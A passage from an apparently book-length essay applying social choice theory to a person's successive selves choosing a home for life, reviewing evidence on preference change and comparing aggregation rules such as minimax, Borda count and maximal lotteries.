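With m options there are m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 sets of three. For ten homes that is 120 sets, so a trustee with five rankings must check 600 short orders. For a hundred homes there are 161,700 sets, which a computer can check quickly. The work grows in proportion to the number of rankings and roughly to the cube of the number of options. As before, the trustee can skip any set of three without a returning preference.

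If the test fails, the trustee should record which selves and options form each forbidden triple. They can then apply the triangle test under each weighting that someone might reasonably propose, since a cycle that appears only under other weightings is not a practical problem.

### Removing selves or options

A profile may fail the test because of only one or two unusual selves. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015) say in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* that real elections almost never satisfy these restrictions exactly, because they usually include some "maverick" voters. They ask how hard it is to find the fewest voters or options that must be removed to restore a restriction. Their results, and earlier ones they collect, are as follows.

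| Restriction | Fewest voters to remove | Fewest options to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | hard | easy |
| Single-crossing | easy | hard |
| Value-restricted | hard | hard |

"Easy" means that some method solves the problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the profile. "Hard" means the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows such a method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difference matters for large elections, but a life with six outlooks has only 64 subsets of selves, and a trustee can try them all.

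There are also shortcuts for larger profiles. Dey (2018), in *Recognizing and Eliciting Weakly Single Crossing Profiles on Trees*, describes work by Edith Elkind and Martin Lackner on restrictions that, like Sen's, forbid certain patterns. Every forbidden triple involves three selves, at least one of which must be removed. If we remove all three and repeat until no forbidden triple is left, we remove at most three times as many selves as necessary. To check whether removing k selves is enough, we can try removing each of the three in turn and then do the same with the next forbidden triple, which gives at most 3ᵏ cases. Both methods also work for removing options instead of selves.

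Finding the smallest removal doesn't justify making it. In the original cycle, the house wins if the flat is removed, the cottage wins if the house is removed, and the flat wins if the cottage is removed. A trustee who drops an option to end a cycle is therefore choosing the winner, unless there is an independent reason to drop it, such as the home having already been sold. Dropping a self takes away the vote of someone who may have to live in the home for decades.

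A nearly value-restricted profile is better used to check whether the unusual selves could change any result. Suppose the trustee sets aside selves with a total weight of two years and finds that the rest are value-restricted. If the remaining selves decide every comparison by a margin of more than two years, putting the others back cannot reverse any result, so there is no cycle even when every self votes.

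## What is known about how preferences change

A trustee who has all of a person's rankings can check them for a forbidden triple, but a trustee who has to forecast some of them needs to know how preferences usually change. No published study seems to have tested directly whether people's rankings form majority cycles over their lives. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same people to rank the same options at several ages, over decades, and then check each person's rankings for cycles. The existing evidence comes from experiments in which people repeat choices over minutes, days or weeks, and from studies that follow broad values or political positions for years.

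### What chance alone would produce

If three selves rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent. It rises to about 6.9 per cent with five selves and 8.8 per cent with a very large number. The chance also rises with the number of options. If three selves rank four options at random, there is no Condorcet winner one time in nine.

A person's successive selves differ from random voters because each inherits most of the memories, habits and commitments of the one before. A majority cycle, however, requires selves with quite different preferences. When three equally weighted selves form a cycle over three options, any two of them disagree about two of the three pairs. The 25-year-old and the 45-year-old, for instance, agree only that the house is better than the cottage. The selves in a cycle therefore disagree more than two voters with random rankings,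 who would disagree about one and a half pairs on average.

Continuity can make cycles much less likely. Take a person's rankings at three ages, and suppose that between one age and the next the person forms an entirely new ranking at random with probability q and otherwise keeps the old one. A cycle needs three different rankings, so the person must form a new one both times, and the chance of a cycle is q²/18. That is 1 in 72 if q is one half and 1 in 450 if q is one fifth.

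Other kinds of change make cycles more likely. Suppose that exactly two random swaps of neighbouring homes separate each self from the next. Half the time, the second swap undoes the first. Otherwise, the new self disagrees with the old one about two pairs of homes, as a cycle requires. The chance of a cycle is then 1 in 8, more than twice the chance with random rankings. A trustee therefore needs evidence about the size and direction of changes, as well as how often they happen.

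### Cycles in one person's repeated choices

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, note that these choices can fluctuate dramatically within a very short time. Researchers often treat a person's most frequent choice as their true preference. This amounts to a majority vote among the person's momentary selves, so it can produce the cycles known as Condorcet's paradox. Regenwetter and Popova looked for such cycles in individuals' choices in the laboratory, and for cases in which majority voting and the Borda count disagree. They also illustrate how complicated the statistical tests for a cycle are.

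A cycle in someone's repeated choices may mean that their ranking of the options keeps changing, or that their preferences are circular at each moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) model the first possibility in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*. They assume that a person has some ranking on every occasion, and that all the variation in the person's choices comes from changes in that ranking rather than from error.

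A trustee can check one consequence of their model. Any single ranking of the three homes agrees with at most two of the statements "the flat is better than the house", "the house is better than the cottage" and "the cottage is better than the flat". The shares of occasions on which the person chooses in line with each statement therefore can't add up to more than 2. This limit is a form of what economists call the *triangle inequality*. In the original example each share is two thirds, so the total is exactly 2. If someone chose in line with each statement 80 per cent of the time, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of rankings could explain.

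A changing ranking can produce a majority cycle by itself, so Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the absence of majority cycles to test whether someone's preferences are transitive.

### Separating error from preference

People can also give circular answers by mistake. Suppose someone has a fixed ranking of three homes and compares them in pairs, and each answer has probability e of being wrong, independently of the others. Their answers are circular if they err only when comparing their first and last choices, or if they err on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The total probability is e(1 − e). With an error rate of 20 per cent, 16 per cent of such people would give circular answers. Asking about each pair three times and taking the more common answer lowers this to about 9 per cent. With an error rate of 6 per cent, the same method lowers the share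 of people giving circular answers from about 6 per cent to about 1 per cent.

In an early experiment in 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner was better than one of the other two on two attributes and worse than the other on two. Seventeen students made choices that formed a cycle, always in the direction favoured by a majority of the attributes. The attributes play the role of voters here, as in the engineer's choice of a design, so the experiment bears on whether each self has a ranking to contribute, not on how preferences change.

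The 17 students who gave circular answers were 27 per cent of May's group. Slips that were equally likely on every pair could hardly explain so many, because they would produce circular answers at a rate of e(1 − e), which never exceeds 25 per cent. But a student who was almost indifferent between two of the partners, and had clear views about the other two pairs, could give circular answers up to half the time, always in the same direction. Each student made each choice only once, so we can't tell from May's counts whether the circular answers came from such near-indifference or from circular preferences.

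Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed 11 sets of three gambles that they expected to produce cycles, and 100 people made every choice twice. In one set, gamble X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. X will probably pay more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X. Butler and Pogrebna's tests suggested that some sets produced intransitive choices.

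Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects that majorities alone can't show whether individuals have circular preferences. If the participants divide equally among three rankings with the same pattern as those at 25, 45 and 65, the majorities form a cycle although nobody's preferences do. Conversely, if a third have circular preferences in one direction, a third have them in the other, and the rest rank the gambles X, Y, Z, the majority ranking is X, Y, Z. Birnbaum adds that the same problems affect one person's data if their preferences change over time.

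He reanalysed the experiment with a *true and error model*, which assumes that each participant's true preferences, which may be circular, stay the same in both rounds, and that each pair of gambles has its own error rate. Under these assumptions, anyone who reverses a choice between rounds has made at least one error, so the reversals can be used to estimate how common errors are.

After allowing for error, three of the 11 sets still gave convincing evidence of circular preferences. Birnbaum estimates that 51, 34 and 38 per cent of participants had circular preferences in those three sets, and 18 per cent on average across all 11. The cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one expected if people choose the gamble that will probably pay more.

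The highest figure, 51 per cent, comes from the set described above. In the first round, 77 people chose Y over X, 75 chose Z over Y and 85 chose X over Z. The total is 237, but 100 people who each had a ranking and made no errors could produce at most 200. In the second round, the total was 175. The participants had ranked the three gambles between the rounds, which may have changed how they chose. Fifty-nine people gave circular answers in this direction in the first round and 39 in the second, but only 26 did so both times. The model also fits this set poorly, so the estimate is uncertain.

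An earlier study, *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (2008), found far less evidence of circular preferences. It used a similar error model to test for intransitive patterns that several theories of choice predict, and found that very few people repeated one.

The time people take to answer can also help separate error from preference. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) rely on the finding that people decide more slowly and less consistently when they are close to indifferent. If cycles came mostly from error, most of them should include at least one slow choice. In two earlier experiments with gambles, the majorities among a participant's own repeated choices formed a cycle in 20.6 and 15.4 per cent of the cases where one was possible. The participant had made every choice quickly in 54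 per cent of the cycles in the first experiment and 90 per cent in the second.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that many of these cycles reflect real preferences. They then developed a stricter test and argue that no model with transitive preferences and random error can explain the cycles it identifies, even if the preferences vary. In the most frequent cycles, participants repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which took them back to where they began.

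*Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* first reported the second experiment, and researchers have disagreed about how to classify its participants. In a commentary on the paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised its index of intransitivity because the index didn't rest on a quantitative model of choice. The later analysis doesn't use that index, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

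Someone who chooses inconsistently on one day may not do so on another. Nitsch (2022) found that measures of how rational a person's choices are had low reliability in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. All this suggests that a trustee can usually expect a self to have a ranking, but should be less confident if the options differ by a series of small trade-offs.

### Changes over days and weeks

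Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied choices about which of two patients should receive a single available kidney. In each of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks, participants compared 60 pairs of hypothetical patients, who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of children and expected years of life gained. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

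When people saw the same pair repeatedly, on average 6 to 20 per cent of each person's answers differed from the one they gave more often, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and changed their answers more often when the features favoured different patients.

An error rate in this range would make many fixed preferences look like returning ones. If someone always prefers patient A but chooses B by mistake 20 per cent of the time, there is a 16 per cent chance that their answers on three occasions will be A, B, A or B, A, B. A trustee who treated each answer as the view of a separate self would then wrongly record a returning preference.

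But error can't easily explain everything that Keswani and colleagues found. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and measured how often the models gave the same answer about new pairs of patients. Matches became slightly less frequent as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Constant random error would make the models differ just as often after one day as after ten, so some participants probably did change how they decided.

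Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median by the stability of their answers and again by the stability of their models. The 147 people in the more stable half on both measures tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important, which is a change in one direction. The 153 in the less stable half on both gave the features noticeably different weights from session to session. Another 55 gave unstable answers although their models stayed stable, as one would expect from people who weigh many features and often find the choice close.

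Even a steady change is hard to interpret. Someone who comes to rely on a single feature may have worked out what matters to them, or may just be tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to know people's reasons.

The instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as the number of questions since training grew. These results don't show how often a person's sessions would form a majority cycle, because the repeated questions covered six separate pairs of patients, and finding a cycle requires answers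 about every pair in a set of three.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as their liking for crowds or spicy food, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Of these planned events, 470 took place and had complete ratings. Between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points after 17.5 per cent of these events, and by at least one point after 69.6 per cent.

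A move of three points is large, but the estimate leaves out events that participants cancelled or delayed. Without those events as a comparison, we can't tell how much of the change came from the event and how much from ordinary variation in how people fill in a survey. The sample is also narrow, since nearly everyone was under 40 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

These data could still provide a small, direct test. The seven surveys give seven rankings of the same 52 items for each person, although with ties, so a researcher could list each person's returning preferences and count the majority cycles. The researcher would first have to estimate how much of the variation is error, and the result would cover only three months of a person's life.

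### Changes over decades

The best evidence on long-term change concerns broad traits and values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on preference change and describes adolescents as especially sensitive to rewards and peers, and older people as more concerned with emotional balance and close relationships. Studies that follow people through adulthood find changes in personality consistent with growing self-control and a longer view of the future. Surveys in many countries find that generations differ in their values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributes this to the conditions people experience early in life, and argues that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. If he is right, core values change less over a person's life than comparing young and old people would suggest.

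These findings give some support to the idea that preferences change mostly in one direction, but they describe averages, and an average can move steadily when no individual does. Suppose one person gives quiet a weight of 0.2 at age 25, 0.8 at 45 and 0.6 at 65, while another gives it 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. The average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, although each person changes direction once. Steady change in a person's traits doesn't rule out cycles either, since growing patience alone can produce a cycle over payment plans.

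Kanwal and Tran also distinguish layers of preference, from momentary wants to goals, commitments and abstract values. Hunger and arousal change what people want for a few hours and then pass, so it must be very common for momentary wants to return to what they were before. Values are more persistent. The choice of a home for life should depend mainly on the slower layers, which is a reason to expect fewer cycles in it than in repeated choices between snacks.

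Surveys of political opinion suggest that some apparent reversals over several years are also noise. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 on Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If their opinions had been changing gradually, answers four years apart should have matched less closely than answers two years apart, but there was little difference. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and answered almost at random. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most did have stable opinions, which vague questions measured badly. On either view, someone who answered yes, then no, then yes need not have changed their mind twice.

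In 2002 Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn used votes on the US Supreme Court to estimate each justice's ideal point in each term, on a scale from liberal to conservative. In 2007 Lee Epstein, Martin, Quinn and Jeffrey Segal used the method to study ideological drift. They found that almost every justice since the 1930s had moved, some left and some right, and that some had changed direction several times.

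If a justice's views lie on one scale, these changes of direction can't create a cycle. But the model assumes a single scale, so its estimates can't reveal a cycle. A justice whose views on police powers and on business regulation moved separately would still appear as a single point moving along a line. The model also assumes that each term's ideal point is probably close to the previous one, which makes sudden changes look more gradual. And since justices don't vote on the same case at 50 and again at 70, the record seldom shows directly whether a particular preference has returned.

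From this evidence, I think most people's selves are probably too alike to form a cycle over any three given options. The risk seems greatest when different needs dominate at different stages of life, as work, children and health do in the example of the three homes. The need for extra bedrooms normally rises and then falls, so a preference that depends on it may well return. How often this completes a cycle is unknown.

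### Reconstructing the rankings of earlier and later selves

People's forecasts of their own preferences can be wrong because of *projection bias*, economists' term for the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will. A 25-year-old with this bias would predict rankings at 45 and 65 that are too similar to their current one, and so would underestimate the chance of a cycle.

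An AI assistant might instead infer a person's rankings from years of conversation. Li and colleagues tested part of this ability with HorizonBench, a set of 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has a six-month conversation history, in which a life event may change some preferences. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference. The model must then choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies normally fits the old preference.

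The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which was possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When a preference had changed, 29.2 per cent of the models' wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty was not specific to change.

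Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 200 of the questions. Given only the relevant conversations, they scored 27 and 58 per cent, slightly less than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The models evidently had trouble working out what a life event implied, even when they didn't have to search for the event. People found this inference easier. Given the old preference and the user's remarks about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions.

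The benchmark's users are simulated, and its correct answers are the ones the generator assigned. A real person might react to the same event differently. The benchmark also tests only the current preference, while a vote among selves requires the earlier ones too, with dates. But failing to notice a change could alter the result of such a vote. If an assistant missed the effect of having children and recorded the 25-year-old's ranking for the 45-year-old as well, it would count two selves with the ranking C, S, V and one with V, C, S. It would then find no cycle, and the flat would win.

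## Rules that still pick an option when there is a cycle

A majority cycle affects the choice only if it includes the top options. If one home beats every other, the trustee can buy it and ignore any cycle among the rest. Otherwise, the trustee should look for the *top cycle*, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. The trustee can find it by starting with an option that wins the most comparisons, adding every option that beats or ties with it, and repeating this for each added option until there are no more to add. If the person always ranks two seaside houses above C, S and V, and the seaside houses tie with each other, the top cycle contains only those two houses, and the trustee only has to choose between them.

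When C, S and V are the only homes available, all three are in the top cycle, so the trustee needs another rule. Suppose the person ranks the homes CSV for 20 years, SVC for the next 25 and VCS for the last 20, and each year counts as one vote.

| Comparison | Years for the winner | Years for the loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| C beats S | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| S beats V | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| V beats C | 45 | 20 | 25 |

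### Overriding the weakest majority

*Minimax* picks the option whose worst defeat is by the smallest margin. The flat loses to the cottage by 25 years, the cottage loses to the house by 25, and the house loses to the flat by only 15, so the house wins.

*Ranked pairs* accepts pairwise results in order of margin, largest first, and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The trustee accepts that S beats V and that V beats C, then skips C's win over S, so the ranking is S, V, C.

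The *Kemeny rule* gives a ranking one point each time a year's self agrees with it about a pair of options. SVC scores 45 for placing S above V, 45 for V above C and 25 for S above C, a total of 115. CSV and VCS score 105 each, and no other ranking scores more than 90, so this rule also picks the house.

Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, note that with three options these rules and several others give the same winner as minimax, except that some of them also break ties. Condorcet apparently resolved three-way cycles this way. Holliday and Pacuit also describe the minimax winner as the option that needs the fewest extra voters to become a Condorcet winner. The house would need 16 more years of an outlook that puts it first, while the flat and the cottage would each need 26.

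Their main theorem gives a deeper reason for using minimax with three options. They require a rule to treat all voters alike and all options alike, and to respond when a voter moves a winning option from last place to first. They also require two less familiar conditions and two technical ones about enlarging the electorate. Any rule that meets all these conditions must choose a minimax winner.

One of the less familiar conditions is *positive involvement*, which says that adding a voter who ranks an option first should never make that option lose. For a trustee who counts years, this means that a longer life with the cottage as favourite shouldn't count against the cottage. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test, including Black's rule, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. Suppose a person ranks the homes SVC for 25 years, VCS for 20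 and CSV for 10. These years produce a cycle, and Black's rule picks the cottage because it has the highest Borda score. If the person then ranks them VSC for another six years, the house beats the cottage by 35 to 26 and the flat by 31 to 30, so Black's rule picks the house, even though the cottage was the favourite in all six added years. Minimax selects the house both times.

The other condition rules out *spoilers*. If an option would win without some rival, and beats that rival head to head, then adding the rival should not make the option lose unless the rival itself wins. In the running example, the flat would win if the cottage were not for sale, but adding the cottage makes the house win. The cottage isn't a spoiler in this sense, because it beats the flat. Minimax therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, which forbids even this kind of influence.

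### The cost of overriding a majority

Minimax picks the home that minimizes the longest time the person would spend preferring any one alternative. Here it picks the house. If the trustee buys the house, the person will spend 40 of the 65 years preferring the flat. With the flat, they would spend 45 years preferring the cottage, and with the cottage, 45 years preferring the house. Minimax ignores how bad the chosen home is for the selves who prefer another, and the house is the third self's last choice.

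These rules also depend heavily on the lengths of the outlooks. When a person holds only the three rankings in the cycle, each home loses to one other, by the total number of years minus twice the number of years it was the favourite. The minimax winner is therefore the favourite of the longest outlook. The house wins because it is the favourite for 25 years and the others for 20 each, but this five-year difference is smaller than the likely error in a forecast made at age 25.

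If each outlook has one vote, minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny all produce a three-way tie. Any other rule that uses only rankings and treats all selves equally and all options equally must also produce a tie, because each home occupies the same position in the cycle. To break the original cycle fairly, a trustee needs more information, such as how long each outlook lasts or how strong each preference is.

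Another problem arises when the trustee divides a life into parts. *Population-consistency* requires that if two electorates would each choose the same option, the combined electorate would choose it too. Minimax can violate this requirement. Suppose a person ranks the homes CVS for 11 years, VSC for 10 and SCV for 10, and later CSV for 12 and SCV for 8. Minimax picks the flat for the first 31 years alone, and also for the last 20 alone, when the flat beats both other homes. Over all 51 years, though, it picks the house, which beats the flat by 28 to 23 and the cottage by 30 to 21.

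Every rule that picks one option and always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one can behave like this, but such cases seem rare. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) cites a proof by Heilmaier that, with a very large number of voters, minimax fails in this way for only 0.37 per cent of the pairs of profiles that have the same winner. The failure is also less troubling in one life than in two districts that merge, because if the trust buys one home for the whole period, nobody acts on the result for either part alone.

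With four or more options, the rules can disagree, and minimax can pick an option that loses to every other. Suppose a person holds each of the three rankings in the cycle for 20 years, and ranks a remote farmhouse above all three homes for 29 of the 60 years and below them for the other 31. The farmhouse loses to each of the other homes by 31 to 29, while each of those homes loses once by 40 to 20. Minimax picks the farmhouse because its worst loss is the narrowest. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) describes minimax's tendency to pick options outside the top cycle as a well-documented flaw.

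The Kemeny rule always picks an option from the top cycle, but near-duplicate options can distort its result. Suppose the trustee adds a second suburban house to the running example, and every self ranks it directly below the first. Keeping a house at the top now requires overriding two majorities of 15, one for the flat over each house. Their total of 30 exceeds the cottage's single majority of 25 over the flat, so the rule overrides that one instead and the flat wins.

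Ranked pairs avoids both problems, so a trustee with a longer list of homes has a good reason to prefer it. It still has some oddities, one of which it shares with every rule that selects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox* proves that under any such rule, with at least four options and at least twelve voters, a voter can sometimes gain by staying away. Selves can't stay away, but a trustee who thinks that past selves should not vote might exclude one and, by doing so, give that self a home it likes better.

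### The Borda count

The Borda count, introduced earlier, here gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Giving 3, 2 and 1 points instead would produce the same order. If each year counts once, the flat gets 2 × 20 + 0 × 25 + 1 × 20 = 60 points, the house 20 + 50 + 0 = 70, and the cottage 0 + 25 + 40 = 65. The house wins again, 5 points ahead of the cottage.

A home's Borda score also equals the total number of years it wins across its pairwise comparisons. The house, for example, wins in 25 years against the flat and in 45 against the cottage. The rule therefore needs only these pairwise counts. It also satisfies population-consistency.

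The Borda count can, however, reject a Condorcet winner. If a person ranks the homes CSV for 30 years and SVC for 25, the flat (C) beats each of the others by 30 to 25, but the house (S) wins the Borda count by 80 points to 60. Among citizens, this looks unfair to the majority. It is easier to defend within one life, because the person never ranks the house below second but ranks the flat last for 25 years.

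The Borda count's dependence on the shortlist is harder to defend. Suppose an estate agent adds another cottage in the same village, slightly worse than the first, and every self ranks it directly below the first. With four homes, first place is worth 3 points. The first cottage now scores 130, the house 115, the flat 80 and the new cottage 65. No self has changed its mind about the original homes, but the first cottage wins because the 20-year outlook that already preferred it to the house now puts one more option between them. A trustee who uses the Borda count should first reduce similar homes to one.

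Developers of AI systems often use a closely related rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers commonly fit a reward model that scores each response, so that a larger gap between two responses' scores predicts a higher chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. If the developer knows how people would choose between every pair, and the model can give each response any score, these scores rank the responses exactly as the Borda count does. Near-duplicates are a practical problem here because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

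An assistant that learns one set of scores from a single user over many years would therefore combine the user's successive selves by something like a Borda count, even if nobody had decided that it should. It would weight each self by the number of comparisons that self supplied. If the person in the example answered twice as many questions a year during the last outlook, the cottage would win with 105 points, against 80 for the flat and 70 for the house. Some developers first replace people's answers about each pair with the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that this leads to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of comparisons they win. In the running example, each home wins one comparison, so all three tie.

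### Drawing lots

A trustee can also let chance decide. To see which probabilities to use, imagine two players who each name a home. The player whose home wins the comparison receives the margin from the other. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities a player can use to name a home without losing on average, whatever the other player does.

If the probabilities of the flat, the house and the cottage are c, s and v, the average results against the three homes are:

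- against the flat, 25v − 15s
- against the house, 15c − 25v
- against the cottage, 25s − 25c

None of these can be negative, and all three are zero when c = s and v is three fifths of each. The probabilities are therefore 5/13 for the flat, 5/13 for the house and 3/13 for the cottage. In a cycle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. The cottage gets the smallest chance because the flat beats the house by the smallest margin.

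Such a lottery always exists, and it is unique if the number of equal votes is odd, as it is here. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery selects it with certainty. For longer lists, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that a computer can find the lottery efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints.

The strongest case for maximal lotteries comes from a theorem. A rule is *cloning-consistent* if adding near-duplicates of one option does not affect the chances of the others. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) shows that, under a few mild assumptions, no rule without lotteries can satisfy both this condition and population-consistency. Maximal lotteries satisfy both, and they are the only rule that does so while dividing an option's chance among its duplicates according to how people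 rank those duplicates. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) first proved the result and presents it as one way to settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because the lottery keeps population-consistency, a defining property of Borda's rule, and still selects the Condorcet winner.

The lottery avoids the conflict in the earlier example of a 51-year life. It gives the flat a chance of 11/31 when applied to the first 31 years alone, and picks it with certainty when applied to the last 20. Because the two parts yield different lotteries, choosing the house for the whole life does not contradict them.

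Choosing at random has some appeal as fair to selves with opposed preferences, since each has some chance of getting its favourite. But a home for life is drawn only once. Whichever home is drawn, the person will prefer a particular alternative for most of their years, and may reasonably resent having lived in the village for decades because of a random number. The trustee must also keep to the first result, because drawing again whenever someone complains would lead to the same series of moves as following the majorities around the cycle.

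### Requiring more than two thirds

A more cautious trustee might act on a comparison only if the winner has more than two thirds of the votes. With three options, such majorities can't form a cycle, because their three shares would add up to more than 2. The total can't exceed 2, since any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle.

In the example, the house beats the cottage with 45 of 65 votes, or 69 per cent, and the cottage beats the flat by the same margin. The flat beats the house with 62 per cent, which is short of the required majority, so the rule leaves that comparison undecided.

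The house is now the only home that nothing beats, so a trustee who must buy something could choose it. But the argument for that choice is indirect, since in most years the person prefers the flat to the house. The threshold rules out cycles, but the remaining results don't form a full ranking.

The threshold has to rise with the number of options. A ranking can agree with at most m − 1 of the m preferences in a cycle of m options, so to rule out every cycle, the rule must require more than three quarters of the votes with four homes and more than nine tenths with ten. Few comparisons will be decisive at such high thresholds. In the original cycle with one vote per self, requiring more than two thirds already settles nothing, because each winner has exactly two thirds.

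The trustee needs only the vote shares, and can ignore small errors in them if the majority is well above the threshold. But a high threshold favours leaving things as they are, which in a country means protecting existing law. In a person's life, an earlier self usually chose the existing arrangement, so a high threshold gives earlier selves an advantage over later ones.

### Adding up utilities

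The rules so far ignore how strongly each self prefers one home to another, although the Borda count gives a rough indication. Suppose the trustee has reliable utilities for the three selves on a common scale, which are hard to obtain, as the earlier discussion of comparing selves showed. Multiplying each utility by the length of the outlook and adding the results gives these totals.

| Home | First self (20 years) | Second self (25 years) | Third self (20 years) | Total |
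|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0 | 9 | 380 |
| S | 9 | 10 | 0 | 430 |
| V | 0 | 9 | 10 | 425 |

The house wins because it has the highest total, and there can be no cycle because ranking homes by a single number always puts them in order. The maximal lottery has an expected total of about 410, which is 20 less than the house's, but it gives the third self an expected utility of 5.8, while the house gives that self zero. A sum of utilities does not measure how evenly the selves share the benefit.

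A small change in one value can also change the result. If the second self values the cottage at 9.5 instead of 9, the cottage wins with a total of 437.5. That self still ranks the homes SVC, so the votes don't change and every rule based on rankings gives the same answer.

The cottage ranks first once the second self's value for it passes 9.2. As Pettigrew explains, a common way to measure such a value is to ask about gambles. The trustee would ask the second self what chance of getting the house, and otherwise the flat, would be exactly as good as getting the cottage for certain. The trustee should buy the house if the answer is 90 per cent and the cottage if it is 95 per cent. Few people can answer such a question so precisely about their present preferences, let alone about those they will have in 20 years.

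Collecting more votes would not solve this problem. Halpern and colleagues show that, except in a special case, the shares of people who prefer each response to each other one are not enough to reliably identify the response with the greatest total welfare, even if there are only two responses. Slightly more information from each person can help, and they describe methods that use two comparisons from each person, choices among three options, or the time a person takes to answer, which can indicate how strong the preference is.

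They also report a guarantee for maximal lotteries in a standard model where people choose less consistently between options they value almost equally. The lottery's worst possible loss of welfare is about as small as any rule can achieve from the pairwise results alone. The bound on this loss grows as choices become more consistent, so the guarantee is weak for selves with settled rankings.

### Utilities relative to the available options

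Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, offer a way to choose the scale. They argue that Arrow's conditions force a planner to ignore relevant context, and illustrate this with an example from Pearce. Four of five children prefer x to y. Under x, each of the four gets 1,001 toys and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, each of the four gets 1,000 toys and the fifth is cured. The rankings of x and y don't show that the four would each gain only one toy while the fifth would die. Similarly, a majority of selves could slightly prefer a home in which the last self cannot live safely.

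Their rule, *menu-contingent utilitarianism*, scales each person's utilities so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds up the utilities across people. They prove that, if there are enough possible options, it is the only rule that satisfies the following conditions. The planner's preferences must follow the axioms of expected utility, respect unanimous preferences and treat everyone alike. The ranking of the available options must not depend on preferences about unavailable ones. Removing an option must not affect the ranking of the others if each person finds some remaining option, or a gamble on the remaining options, just as good as the one removed.

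Peitler and Schlag apply the rule to disagreements among one person's selves, counting a separate self for each period. In the homes example, each self's utilities already run from 0 to 10, so the trustee only divides them by ten. With one self for each year, the house scores 43, the cottage 42.5 and the flat 38. With one self for each outlook, all three score 1.9. The requirement to treat selves alike therefore doesn't settle whether to count them by year or by outlook.

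The rule makes the result depend on which options are available. Suppose the trust could also buy a houseboat, which the first and third selves value at 5 and the second at −10. Every self prefers the flat to the houseboat, so the trustee would never buy the houseboat. But the second self's scale now runs from −10 to 10, which raises the flat's rescaled value for that self from 0 to 0.5. The flat's total becomes 50.5, the cottage's 43.75 and the house's 43, so the flat wins.

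Peitler and Schlag think some dependence of this kind is reasonable. They cite Amartya Sen's example of a guest who politely declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. The houseboat doesn't seem to give such a reason, since the flat suits the second self as badly as before. Peitler and Schlag also describe a version that measures each person's utilities against all possible options, available or not. This makes the houseboat's presence in the sale irrelevant, but it brings back Pettigrew's problem of the man who imagines worse and worse tortures.

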